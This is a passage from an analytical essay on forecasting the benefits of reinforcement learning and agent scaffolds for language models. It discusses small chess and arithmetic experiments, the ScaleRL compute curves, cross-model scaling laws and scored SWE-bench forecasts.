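RL early in pretraining has helped in other experiments. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes RL applied directly to checkpoints from one pretraining run. The training questions were modelled on those in GSM8K and MATH, and the reward depended only on the final answer. Checkpoints pretrained on as few as 4 billion tokens improved significantly on both benchmarks. In chess, RL on weakly pretrained models gave only limited gains, so the point at which RL becomes worthwhile evidently depends on the task and the training data.

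### Teaching GPT-2 to reason

A general model that predates reasoning models is a harder test. In June 2026, Hugh Zhang reported that GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model OpenAI released in 2019, solved 24% of the problems in GSM8K after SFT on reasoning traces and then RL.

In Google's 2022 experiments, prompting models under 10 billion parameters to reason mostly lowered their scores on school-level problems, and Lambert says base models became good enough for reasoning RL in about 2024. Zhang's result shows that GPT-2 can learn to solve such problems by reasoning, despite its small size and old pretraining. GPT-2 is also a cleaner test than a recent small model, because its pretraining data predates reasoning models.

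However, the experiment is weak evidence that someone could have foreseen reasoning RL. A newer model wrote the traces for SFT, and nobody in 2019 had such a model. Without the traces, GPT-2 would rarely produce a correct solution, so RL would have almost nothing to reinforce. Some of the ability behind the final 24% was therefore distilled from a much stronger model. The 24% also combines the effects of SFT and RL, but a forecaster would need to know how much RL added after SFT and how that gain varied across base models.

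A fairer test of whether the effect could have been foreseen would replace the generated traces with solutions written by people, such as the several thousand in GSM8K's training set. If GPT-2 still gained from RL after SFT on these solutions, researchers could reasonably say that a small laboratory could have shown the effect years before DeepSeek-R1.

Such experiments have become very cheap. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who estimates that training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000. Karpathy can now spend about three hours and $73 to train a model that beats it on a combined score from 22 tests. Researchers could pretrain dozens of models at this level and apply SFT and RL to each. If they used recent web text, though, some of it might come from reasoning models, and they would lose the advantage of GPT-2's training data, which predates those models.

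### Thresholds in puzzles and arithmetic

TinyZero, an early replication of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's method, used a small task but still started from an existing base model. In January 2025, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, applied RL to Qwen2.5 models on the number puzzle Countdown. The model with 0.5 billion parameters learned only to guess and stop. Models with 1.5 billion or more learned to try combinations, check them and correct themselves. The team said the RL cost less than $30.

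Gan and Isola's random weight changes also began to work well on Countdown at about 1.5 billion parameters. The two methods are very different but start to help at a similar size, which suggests that the limit lies in the base model. But TinyZero needed little compute only because Alibaba had already pretrained its base model. Alibaba used up to 18 trillion tokens to pretrain the Qwen2.5 models. For a model with 3 billion parameters, that takes about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, as much as GPT-3. TinyZero therefore shows the effect of a small amount of RL on a model with few parameters, but it is weak evidence about base models that take little compute to pretrain.

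A still simpler task lets researchers follow the whole mechanism. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find the parity, or product, of a list of numbers, each 1 or −1. Some training examples give only the answer, while the others also show the running product at each step. For the list −1, 1, −1, −1, the running products are −1, −1, 1 and −1. A network learns the step-by-step version quickly, but finding the parity of a long list in one step is extremely hard to learn.

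Let p be the share of training examples that show the steps. After pretraining, a model writes out the steps with probability p and gets the answer right. Otherwise it guesses and is right half the time. With p = 0.25, randomly sampled answers are correct 62.5% of the time. But under greedy decoding, where the model always chooses its most probable next token, it never writes out the steps, because after the first number it stops with probability 0.6 and continues with probability 0.4. Its accuracy is then 50%.

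The switch comes at p = 1/3, where stopping and continuing are equally likely. Above this value, greedy decoding writes out every step and is always correct. A small increase in p across 1/3 moves the measured accuracy from chance to perfect, although the probability of correct reasoning barely changes.

RL can carry a model across this line. In the simplest version, the training software keeps the correct answers and trains the model on them. All the step-by-step answers survive but only half of the guesses, so the share of answers with steps grows in each round:

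p_next = 2p / (1 + p)

One round raises the share from 0.25 to 0.4, and greedy decoding becomes perfect. Starting from 0.01 takes six rounds, because each round only doubles the odds. Tsilivis and colleagues proved, for a simplified linear model, that the method learns parity efficiently unless examples with steps become exponentially rare as the list gets longer.

Their transformers behaved in much the same way. With lists of 50 numbers and p = 0.25, greedy accuracy remained at chance after more than 10 million pretraining examples. It then rose to 100% after a small amount of RL, whether they used Group Relative Policy Optimization or REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. RL sometimes failed when they began it too early in pretraining.

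Multiplication gave a similar result. The team trained GPT-2-style networks from scratch on multiplication problems, some with the full working and some with only the answer. When a quarter of the five-digit examples included the working, RL raised greedy accuracy from near zero to near 100%. For seven-digit numbers with the working in only a tenth of examples, none of three pretraining runs learned the procedure in 38 hours of processor time, and RL could not help. A small network can therefore show a threshold for RL, and researchers can move that threshold by changing the data or the length of the numbers.

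The team assumed that the pretraining data contains correct worked examples, if only rarely. This may be true of school arithmetic on the web, but it is less clearly true of the hardest problems that frontier models now solve. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that rewarding only the final answer can lead a one-layer transformer to work through a graph step by step, but this also requires suitable training data.

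### Reinforcement learning with no pretraining

If RL itself were too erratic to forecast, no choice of base model would help. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether RL is predictable without pretraining in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026). They trained agents from scratch in two video games, the space shooter Starpilot and the survival game Craftax.

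The team first fitted laws for the best batch size and learning rate. They then trained networks of several widths at budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP and fitted laws for the best model size and the best performance. They checked these laws with larger runs at 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The researchers needed an unusual measure of performance because the average game score improved in jumps, since the points a game awards don't track learning evenly. They compared the agents in pairs on the same 1,024 game instances and counted the one with the higher score as the winner. From the results they calculated Elo ratings, which are also used for chess players. The best rating rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute. An agent trained with ten times more compute than another should therefore beat it nearly 80% of the time.

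| Game | Forecast at 10¹⁸ FLOP | Result | Forecast at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 1,152 | 1,111 | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 2,043 | 2,088 | 2,267 | 2,186 |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred times the largest budget in the fit, both forecasts were about 80 points too high, an error of 11 percentage points in the expected win rate. That is a good result for such a long extrapolation, and the Craftax agent more than doubled the best published score. But performance on Craftax may be starting to level off. The last tenfold increase in compute added about 98 points, less than half what the law implied. At this scale the team trained only the model size their law predicted would be best, so a different size might have done better.

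Whether the small runs were informative depended on the choice of measurement. Average game score, the more obvious measure, would have been a poor basis for a forecast. In Starpilot the fitted line extrapolated badly, and in Craftax it did not fit even the small runs.

Very small runs in Craftax were misleading on any measure. At 10¹⁴ FLOP a larger network beat a smaller one, at 3 × 10¹⁴ the smaller one was better, and at 10¹⁵ the larger one led again. The researchers think the agents first learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting when they discovered that entering the dungeon gave more reward, so the larger network's extra capacity no longer helped. Zheng and colleagues conclude that scaling laws may not exist for every environment.

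These agents had no pretrained base model, so the study is not direct evidence of how much a technique that depends on one gains from better pretraining. But it weakens the argument that forecasting is difficult because of RL in general.

### What a narrow domain provides cheaply

The main objection to all these small experiments is that they give the model a head start. RL builds on a prior, the set of tendencies that a model brings to a task before it receives any rewards, and a narrow domain supplies a strong prior with very little compute. A chess position in these puzzles offers about two dozen legal moves, so a player who chooses among them at random solves a one-move puzzle about once in 24 attempts. A model that has to write a page of algebra can't rely on chance in this way. The chess networks also devote all of their capacity to chess, while a general model learns mathematics from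 a small share of its training text. For general models, acquiring a good prior is the part that takes the most compute, and the small experiments avoid it.

Advocates of small runs can accept this and still claim that the form of the law carries over. The scaling law for pretraining is a precedent, since the Chinchilla formula fits chess well but with different constants. Doubling the number of tokens removes about 38% of the loss due to limited data in chess, compared with about 18% in language by the original Chinchilla fit, or 22% by the corrected one. The joint law may behave in the same way, with loss setting the level and tokens influencing the slope in both domains, but with constants that researchers have to measure again for each. The mathematical check gives this limited support. Shen and colleagues present their numbers as a description of how the two stages interact, and warn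 against using them as quantitative predictions for language models.

A forecaster who knew the form of the joint law would know what to record and how many runs to plan for. Its two terms contain six constants, so fitting them to general models would take at least several base models, each good enough and given enough RL to show a measurable slope. The need for good enough models is a milder version of the argument for strong base models, though the 1-billion-parameter experiment suggests that they can be far below the frontier if the pretraining data is well chosen.

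The chess networks with 20 and 50 million parameters also learned from a stronger model, much as GPT-2 did, because the 200-million-parameter model produced the reasoning traces for every size. Having each model generate its own traces would be a stricter test, and might show smaller gains for the smallest models.

Some techniques will be harder to study in small models than reasoning RL. An agent scaffold for software work needs a model that can read documentation and interpret error messages, and it isn't obvious which narrow task would pose a similar difficulty for a network with 50 million parameters.

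Researchers also had the benefit of hindsight when they built TinyZero and the chess pipeline. Large models had already shown that reasoning RL works, so they knew what effect to look for and which stages to include. Success in a miniature setting would not have been enough to predict success in language. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess by RL in 2017, without any human games, but that did not show when RL would start to work on language models.

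On the other hand, lack of compute would not have prevented these experiments in 2019. A laboratory that could afford to train GPT-2 could have pretrained the chess models, and an algorithm from 1992 was good enough for the parity experiment. By testing a few model sizes and amounts of pretraining, the laboratory could have found that the gain from RL grows with the quality of the base model. That would have been a reason to try RL again on each new generation of language models, even without a forecast of which generation would benefit first.

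## The case for short training runs on a strong model

The chess and arithmetic experiments reduced the compute needed for RL by using small base models. A researcher can instead use a strong base model and a short RL run. The strong model already solves some of the problems, so RL has correct answers to reinforce, and the researcher does not have to guess where the threshold lies. After the short run, the researcher fits a curve to the scores and extends it to the compute of the full run.

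The base model is still expensive, but the saving grows as developers spend more on RL. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that RL compute rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, and by a similar factor between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri's team, working mostly at Meta, wanted to make RL as predictable as pretraining. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor running for one hour). In most runs, they applied RL to an 8-billion-parameter model that they had first fine-tuned on examples of reasoning.

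They measured the pass rate, the average share of correct answers. A pass rate cannot exceed 1, and in practice it may level off well below that. They therefore fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL, and R₀ is the pass rate before RL. A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the curve approaches as C grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, since the denominator is 2 when C equals C_mid. B sets how steeply the curve rises around that midpoint. The values of R₀, A, C_mid and B are specific to one base model, one set of training problems and one version of the RL method.

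To get data for a fit, the team held back 1,000 problems from their mathematics training collection. Every 100 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each problem. A program then tried ceilings from 0.45 to 0.80 and a range of midpoints, found the best B for each pair, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error.

The team normally leaves the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the training problems, out of its fits. The pass rate climbs quickly and almost in a straight line during this period, and follows the sigmoid only afterwards. Including the early scores made little difference in the team's most stable runs, but in less stable ones the scores often levelled off too soon or strayed from the curve. A run on 80 GPUs, the team's typical number, takes about 19 hours to reach 1,500 GPU-hours, so a trial of a few hours would end before the period normally used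 for fitting begins.

### Why early scores do not fix the ceiling

Suppose a model starts with a pass rate of 0.20 and has a ceiling of 0.60, with B = 1 and C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours. After 2,000 GPU-hours it has made half of the possible gain of 0.40, so its pass rate is 0.40. After 8,000 it has made 1 / (1 + 2,000/8,000), or 0.8, of the gain, so its pass rate is 0.52. After 32,000 its pass rate is about 0.58, so the last 24,000 GPU-hours add only about 6 percentage points.

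Now suppose a second model also starts at 0.20 but has a ceiling of 0.80, with B = 0.85 and C_mid = 4,520 hours.

| RL compute, GPU-hours | Pass rate with a ceiling of 0.60 | Pass rate with a ceiling of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| 1,000 | 0.333 | 0.330 |
| 2,000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 8,000 | 0.520 | 0.571 |
| 32,000 | 0.576 | 0.704 |

From 500 to 2,000 hours, the two curves stay within about 0.3 percentage points of each other. Even with 16,000 answers per measurement, chance can shift a measured pass rate by about 0.4 points, so a researcher who stopped at 2,000 hours could not tell which curve the model was on. By 32,000 hours, the two curves would differ by 13 points.

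A researcher can estimate the ceiling from the scores only once the curve starts to bend. Before that, a higher ceiling approached slowly looks the same as a lower one approached quickly. More measurements would reduce the noise, but the researcher learns much more by extending the run past the midpoint.

### Forecasting a run of 100,000 GPU-hours

After comparing many versions of RL, Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a method called ScaleRL. They ran it on the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, fitted the sigmoid to the scores up to 50,000 hours and extended the curve to 100,000. The fitted ceiling was 0.645. The later scores followed the curve closely and levelled off near 0.65.

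They repeated the test on Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model with 17 billion active parameters. They fitted the curve to the first 16,000 hours and extended it to 45,000, and the later scores again stayed close to it.

The choice of formula mattered a great deal. The team also fitted a power law, the curve researchers use for pretraining, to the same scores from the 8-billion-parameter run. This fit put the ceiling at 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solved every problem. When the team left out the scores before 5,000 hours, the power law gave 0.74, while the sigmoid still gave 0.645. The power law gave the right ceiling only when they fitted it to the late part of the run alone, which a researcher with a short run does not have.

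These are good forecasts, but the fitted portions were not short. The published constants for the 100,000-hour run (B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909) imply that the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by the end. The second half of the run could therefore add at most about 3 percentage points, whatever the starting score, so a forecast of no further change would also have been close.

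| Run | Fitted up to, GPU-hours | Share of eventual gain by then | Checked at, GPU-hours | Share of eventual gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, standard ScaleRL | 8,000 | 90% | 16,000 | 97% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16,000 | 90% | 45,000 | 98% |
| 8B model, longest run | 50,000 | 93% | 100,000 | 98% |

These shares are calculated from the fitted constants. In all three cases, the fitted part of the run extended to at least three times C_mid. The tests are therefore good evidence that a developer can tell when more RL will bring little improvement, which could save a lot of compute. They are much weaker evidence about forecasts made before the midpoint, when most of the gain is still to come.

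The longest ScaleRL run also used a lot of compute. For comparison, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours, on older processors, for all of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL. Even half of the ScaleRL run is small only compared with the much larger RL runs developers have done since.

### Methods that lead early and finish lower

Developers often use short runs to choose between methods, but a short run can favor the wrong one. A method whose sigmoid has a low midpoint and a low ceiling will at first beat one with a high midpoint and a high ceiling. In *ScaleRL*, for example, increasing the maximum answer length from about 14,000 tokens to about 32,000 raised the fitted ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645 but delayed the midpoint from 2,542 hours to 11,272.

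If both runs started from a pass rate of 0.30, the fitted curves would put the shorter answers ahead by 0.60 to 0.53 at 16,000 hours. The longer answers would overtake them at around 35,000 hours. Larger batches, in which the model answers more problems before each update, also performed worse at first but better by the end. The ranking of the tiny Craftax agents changed in a similar way as their compute grew.

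Comparing fitted ceilings instead of current scores helps with this problem, and the team recommends choosing methods that way. But when the team repeated the same ScaleRL run three times, the fitted ceiling varied by up to 0.015 in either direction, so they treat differences of less than 0.02 as too small to count. Ceilings of 0.610 and 0.645 differ by more than that, but many of the choices they tested had smaller effects.

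Some short runs also fail to show that a method will later break down. The team's version of the DeepSeek method became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, and their own starting method after about 3,500. The cause seemed to be that the models' answers grew until the software cut off too many of them at the length limit. Training usually went wrong once this happened to 10–15% of answers. The pass rate in the first few thousand GPU-hours would not have revealed the problem, but the share of cut-off answers would have given some warning.

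The ceiling depends on engineering details as well as on the base model. During RL, one set of processors generates the answers and another updates the model, and small rounding differences between them distort the updates. In an early version of the method, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. This change made little difference on the 8-billion-parameter model once the team had adopted the rest of ScaleRL.

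A forecast from a short run therefore describes what one method will achieve with one base model, not the upper limit of what that model can learn. A forecast fitted before the fix to the arithmetic would have been 9 points too low for the same model after a few weeks of engineering.

### Two curves that part only after the fit

Khatri and colleagues made their forecasts for held-back problems from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on AIME 2024 also rose with RL compute, but in runs with small batches, benchmark scores stagnated while the pass rate on the held-back problems kept improving. This is a significant limit because most forecasters care about tasks that the model did not train on.

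Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested extrapolation directly on benchmarks. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base twice, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued training to step 350. Each run had then used nearly twice as much compute as at step 200.

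One of the curves was the sigmoid. The other was a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

R = R₀ + b × ln(C / C_ref)

Here b is the gain per unit of log compute, and C_ref is the compute at which the line equals the starting score R₀. The line has no ceiling. Several groups, including Shen and colleagues in their joint law for chess, have used it because it resembles the middle of a sigmoid.

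Up to step 200, both curves fitted the scores almost equally well. For AIME 2024 in the run with mathematics and code, the sigmoid explained 99% of the variation and the line 98%. For step 350, the published formulas give a score of about 46% from the sigmoid and 55% from the line. The model had already scored 46% at step 200, so the sigmoid predicted almost no further improvement, while the line predicted another 9 points.

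This run levelled off, and the sigmoid was closer than the line on AIME, on MATH500 (an easier benchmark) and on ACPBench (a planning test). In the run with mathematics alone, the line was closer. The two runs used the same base model and most of the same problems, and a forecaster could not have known which curve to trust from how well each fit the data up to step 200.

The fitted ceilings were as unstable as the invented example above suggests. For the mathematics run, the sigmoid gave a ceiling of 100% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark on which the model had reached only 35%. For the run with code, the ceiling on the same benchmark was 48.5% when the team measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in training steps. Khatri's search only considered ceilings up to 80%, so it could not have returned 100%, but the ceilings it found were well below that limit.

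Even so, forecasts for mathematics benchmarks and for the average over benchmarks were reliable up to about twice the compute used in the fit. Forecasts for coding and planning varied more, probably in part because most of the training problems were mathematical, so scores in the other subjects depended on how well the new skills transferred. Single benchmarks were also noisier than the average.

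Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation for why two different formulas can fit the same run. They analysed a simplified model that picks a reasoning strategy and then carries it out, with RL making successful strategies more likely. They proved that the sigmoid and the line both approximate this model's progress over a limited stretch of training, and that the possible error grows roughly with the square of the stretch's width. On this account, neither formula is an exact law of RL. Both would fit a short stretch well, so a good fit there is little evidence about the far end of the curve.

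### Predicting ordinary RL runs from their first fifth

Cheng's team and Khatri's team each studied a few carefully managed runs. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such forecasts on the runs that researchers publish. They collected 682 public training runs, including a test set of 150 RL runs from more than 20 projects. Each forecaster had to predict eight later points in a run from its first 20%.

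The scoring compares each forecast with the simplest possible one, which repeats the last observed value:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of repeating the last value)

A skill of 1 means the forecast was perfect, 0 means it was no better than assuming no change, and a negative skill means it was worse than that.

| Forecaster | Loss curves from pretraining and fine-tuning | Reward curves from RL |
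|---|---|---|
| Best curve-fitting method | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Best language model | 0.66 | 0.43 |

Compared with forecasting no change, the best curve-fitting method cut error by 62% on loss curves but by only 13% on RL rewards. Reward curves are noisy, which makes the no-change forecast hard to improve on.

The language models did better partly because they were also given each run's settings, a description of the experiment and some of its code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the best of them on RL, scored 0.33 without the description and code and 0.43 with them. How researchers set up an RL run evidently affects its course in ways that its early scores don't show. Even the best language model removed less than half of the error.

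Zhao and colleagues also tested whether forecasts help decide which of several related runs to continue. On pretraining runs, the forecasts saved a good deal of compute. On RL runs, they were no better than continuing whichever run was ahead at the 20% mark. That rule fails when the early leader has a lower ceiling, which is where a better forecast would be most useful.

More data from past runs did not solve the problem either. The team trained a 9-billion-parameter model to forecast from the early part of a run. As they enlarged its training set from 918 public runs to 8,727, its skill on RL fell from −0.08 to −0.64, although it came to match the best language models on loss curves.

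These results are much less encouraging than ScaleRL's, but the two are compatible. Khatri's team observed at least a third of each run, measured progress with 16,000 answers to the same problems, and had already rejected the methods that became unstable. Many public projects record only the reward on the problems the model is currently training on. Short RL runs are most informative when researchers design them for forecasting, with a stable method, a fixed set of test problems and enough answers to each.

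### From one base model to the next

To forecast the results of RL on a stronger base model that nobody has trained yet, a researcher has to run the same RL on several existing base models and find a pattern across the results.

Meta describes something like this as its practice. In April 2026 it announced Muse Spark, the first model from its Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta, in its technical post on the model, credits its RL with "smooth, predictable gains" and presents Muse Spark as the first in a series, in which the company checks each generation before training a larger one. Cheng and colleagues cite the post for scores on training problems that rose linearly with the logarithm of RL steps. According to a summary in besthub.dev's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark*, this held for both pass@1 and pass@16, and accuracy on separate test problems also rose.

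That is useful evidence that RL can progress smoothly on a large commercial model. But finding a smooth trend in a finished run is easier than correctly forecasting an unfinished one. In Cheng's experiment, for example, a straight line fitted one run very well until the run levelled off.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, made an actual prediction across base models. They applied the same RL method to seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using about 50,000 mathematics problems. They measured the test loss L, which here means the share of 500 held-back problems that a model gets wrong, and fitted this law:

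log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

C is the RL compute and N the number of parameters. E(N) sets the level of the line for each model. The slope k(N) is the learning efficiency, which shows how quickly errors fall as RL compute grows. It depends on model size as follows:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

K_max is the efficiency that very large models approach, and N₀ is the model size at which efficiency is half of K_max. The team fitted both constants to models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found K_max = 0.152 and N₀ = 17.4 billion for base models. The efficiency they then predicted for the 72-billion-parameter model closely matched its results.

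| Parameters | Learning efficiency k(N) | Errors removed by ten times more RL compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.004 | 1% |
| 7 billion | 0.044 | 10% |
| 32 billion | 0.098 | 20% |
| 72 billion (predicted) | 0.122 | 25% |

The values in the table follow from the fitted constants. They suggest why a researcher with only the smallest model might conclude that RL does not work, since a tenfold increase in compute would remove just one error in a hundred. But according to the formula, the benefit at this size is small but not zero, and it rises smoothly as the model gets larger. The chess experiments showed a similar pattern.

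The law predicts how steeply the larger model will improve, but not how well it will score. Tan and colleagues give no formula for E(N), so a forecaster still needs at least one measurement from the larger model to set the height of the line. For example, with an efficiency of 0.122, ten times more RL compute would take a model from 60% errors to 45%, or from 50% to 38%, depending on where it starts. A more detailed formula in an appendix to the study also needed two constants measured on the 72-billion-parameter model.

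The line also has no upper limit, so extending it far enough would predict that every model eventually solves every problem. The power law in the ScaleRL test had the same flaw. Tan's team notes that the learning curves are S-shaped over a wider range, so their straight line is best read as describing the steep middle part.

The constants differ between families of models. The team repeated the experiment on Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The same formula fitted well, but K_max was 0.074, about half its value for the comparable Qwen2.5 models. A forecaster who used both constants from Qwen would have expected the 70-billion-parameter Llama model to learn about one and a half times as fast as it did. The extrapolation in size was also modest, from 32 billion to 72 billion parameters. The formula applies to mathematics, and the same training barely changed the models'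 scores in coding and science and made some of the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

### What the ladder cost to build

The base models in Tan's study took far more compute than the small models in a pretraining ladder, although the two designs look alike. A ladder's small models take a tiny fraction of the large model's compute. If Alibaba trained even the smallest Qwen2.5 model on the full 18 trillion tokens, pretraining that model took 6 × (5 × 10⁸) × (1.8 × 10¹³), or about 5.4 × 10²² FLOP. That is more than 800 times the largest pretraining budget in the chess experiments and over half of what the largest Delphi model took.

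On the same assumption, pretraining the six models in the fit took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, or about 80% of the 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for the 72-billion-parameter model at the top of the ladder. Delphi's pretraining forecast, by contrast, used 300 times less compute than the run it predicted.

A series of models trained with less compute might work as well. Alibaba built the Qwen2.5 models as products, and trained the small ones on far more data than a forecaster would need. Shen's team saw RL gains in language with a 1-billion-parameter model, although its training data was mostly mathematics. That model took about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, a thirtieth of the estimate for the smallest Qwen2.5 model. Khatri and colleagues say a natural next step for their work is a scaling law that covers pretraining compute, model size and RL data together.

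## The case for forecasting from models that already exist

Pretraining the series of Qwen2.5 models in Tan's study took a great deal of compute, but Tan's team did not have to do it because Alibaba had already released the models. Developers have released hundreds of others, at many levels of ability. A forecaster could therefore skip new small runs, test a technique on existing models, and extrapolate the relationship between a model's ability and the technique's benefit to stronger models.

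The obstacle is that models from different developers don't form a single series. MiMo-7B and Llama 3 8B took similar amounts of compute to pretrain but differ enormously in mathematical ability. To place them on a single scale, a forecaster needs a measure other than compute or parameter count.

### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, built such a scale from benchmark scores. Their method works like this:

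1. Collect the scores of many models on standard benchmarks. The team used 77 base models from 21 families and tests of general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics and programming.
2. Reduce each model's scores to a few capability scores. The team used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of benchmarks along which the models differ most. Three combinations captured about 97% of the variation. The first, roughly a measure of general ability, captured nearly 80%.
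3. Within each family, relate the capability scores to pretraining compute.
4. Across all families, fit a sigmoid that turns the capability scores into a score on a harder task.

The third and fourth steps use these formulas:

S = θ_f × log C + ν_f

Y = 1 / (1 + e^−(β·S + α))

S is the set of capability scores, C is the pretraining compute, and Y is the accuracy on the harder task. The constants θ_f and ν_f are specific to each model family f and describe how efficiently its developer turned compute into ability. The weights β and the constant α are the same for every family, so a single curve can be fitted to all the models. Within families, the straight line in the first formula explained more than 90% of the variation in general ability.

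To test the method, Ruan and his co-authors fitted their curves to the 47 models that were trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicted the other 30. The largest Delphi model used slightly more compute than that limit. They also registered predictions in May 2024 and checked them in September against newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up on several tasks that earlier researchers had described as emergent, meaning that success seemed to appear suddenly at a certain scale.

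### Predicting the gain from a prompt

Google's researchers concluded in 2022 that one could not tell from small models how much chain-of-thought prompting would help large ones. Ruan and colleagues tested this on GSM8K by fitting one curve to models' scores without chain-of-thought prompting and another to their scores with it. The distance between the curves is the predicted benefit at each level of ability.

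Two curves, one with reasoning and one without, can work where extrapolating the benefit itself would fail. As an invented example, suppose there is a single capability score S, and the exponent β·S + α is 0.5S − 3 without reasoning and 1.2S − 3.5 with it.

| Capability score | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Benefit, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% | −2 |
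| 1 | 8% | 9% | +2 |
| 2 | 12% | 25% | +13 |
| 3 | 18% | 52% | +34 |

A researcher with models at 0 and 1 would see a benefit close to zero. But accuracy with reasoning triples between the two models, while accuracy without it rises by only about 60%. Because the two curves differ in slope, extending them suggests a large benefit further up the scale.

Curves fitted to the weaker models predicted the stronger ones well, both with and without reasoning. Curves based on compute or parameter count were less reliable. The team also tested self-consistency, in which the model writes several chains of thought and gives the most common answer. Its benefit grew much less with ability than the benefit of reasoning did. General knowledge and programming skill had more weight in the curve with reasoning than in the one without, so a developer who improves those skills should gain more from reasoning.

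The variety of models probably helped. Microsoft's small Phi models and the DeepSeek-Coder models began to benefit from reasoning earlier than other families, which gave the team some evidence of the effect even at low compute. Google's 2022 study included only a few sizes from each family.

The team applied the same method to two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, holding out the top 10% of models and predicting their scores from the rest. The predictions for GPT-4 and Claude 2 were accurate, although every model in the fit scored at least 10 points lower. Programming skill again mattered a lot. These results are encouraging, but the test set had only a few models, and the scaffolds of the time were simple.

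### Forecasts of agents, scored

Ruan's curves estimate a model's agent score from its known benchmark results. Forecasting a future model's score also requires predicting its general ability. Pimpale and colleagues did this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), which compared six methods. Some predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date, while others first predicted an intermediate measure of ability.

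The forecasts were made in two steps, according to a summary by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The first step predicts the Elo rating of the best models from their release date. This rating is based on votes by people who compare two chatbots' answers and choose the better one. The second step predicts an agent's benchmark score from the Elo rating.

The team made separate forecasts for agents with a simple scaffold and for the best agents anyone would build. Scaffolding made a large difference in their data. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) quotes their figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problem reports from Python projects, where the agent must write a fix that passes hidden tests. The model scored 33% with little effort put into the scaffold and 62.2% with a lot.

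The outcomes are now known. The closest match to the simple scaffold is mini-SWE-agent, a basic loop that gives the model only a command line. SWE-bench uses it to compare models on equal terms. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey of agent systems, reports a score of 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 with this scaffold, and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) page lists 97.0% for Claude Opus 5. For the best agents, the *SWE-bench Verified* page from There's AI For That collects developer-reported scores, and Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* page adds one for Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

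| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold, start of 2026 | 54% | 76.8% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Best agents, start of 2026 | 87% | 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Simple scaffold passes 90% | January 2028 | By September 2026 (97.0%, Claude Opus 5) |
| Best agents pass 90% | Around March 2026 | April 2026 (93.9%, Claude Mythos) |

The forecast for the best agents was good. It was 6 points too high at the start of 2026 and put the 90% mark about a month too early. The forecast for the simple scaffold was 23 points too low, and agents passed 90% at least 15 months before the date it gave.

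Part of the miss may come from comparing different scaffolds. The survey lists 49.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with another openly available scaffold, well above the 33% in the forecasters' data, so mini-SWE-agent may be better than the scaffold they had in mind. According to Apollo Research, the method also did not account for the gains from letting models think for longer, and some forecasters already suspected that their estimates were too low.

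The two forecasts imply that a better scaffold would add 33 points at the start of 2026. For Claude Opus 4.5, the developer's score and the score with mini-SWE-agent differed by only 4 points. Overall ability followed the trend fairly well, but the benefit of the scaffold did not, and the scaffold is the technique whose benefit depends on the base model. The benefit has to shrink as scores approach 100%, but at around 77% there was still room for more than 4 points.

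### How scaffold gains change with model strength

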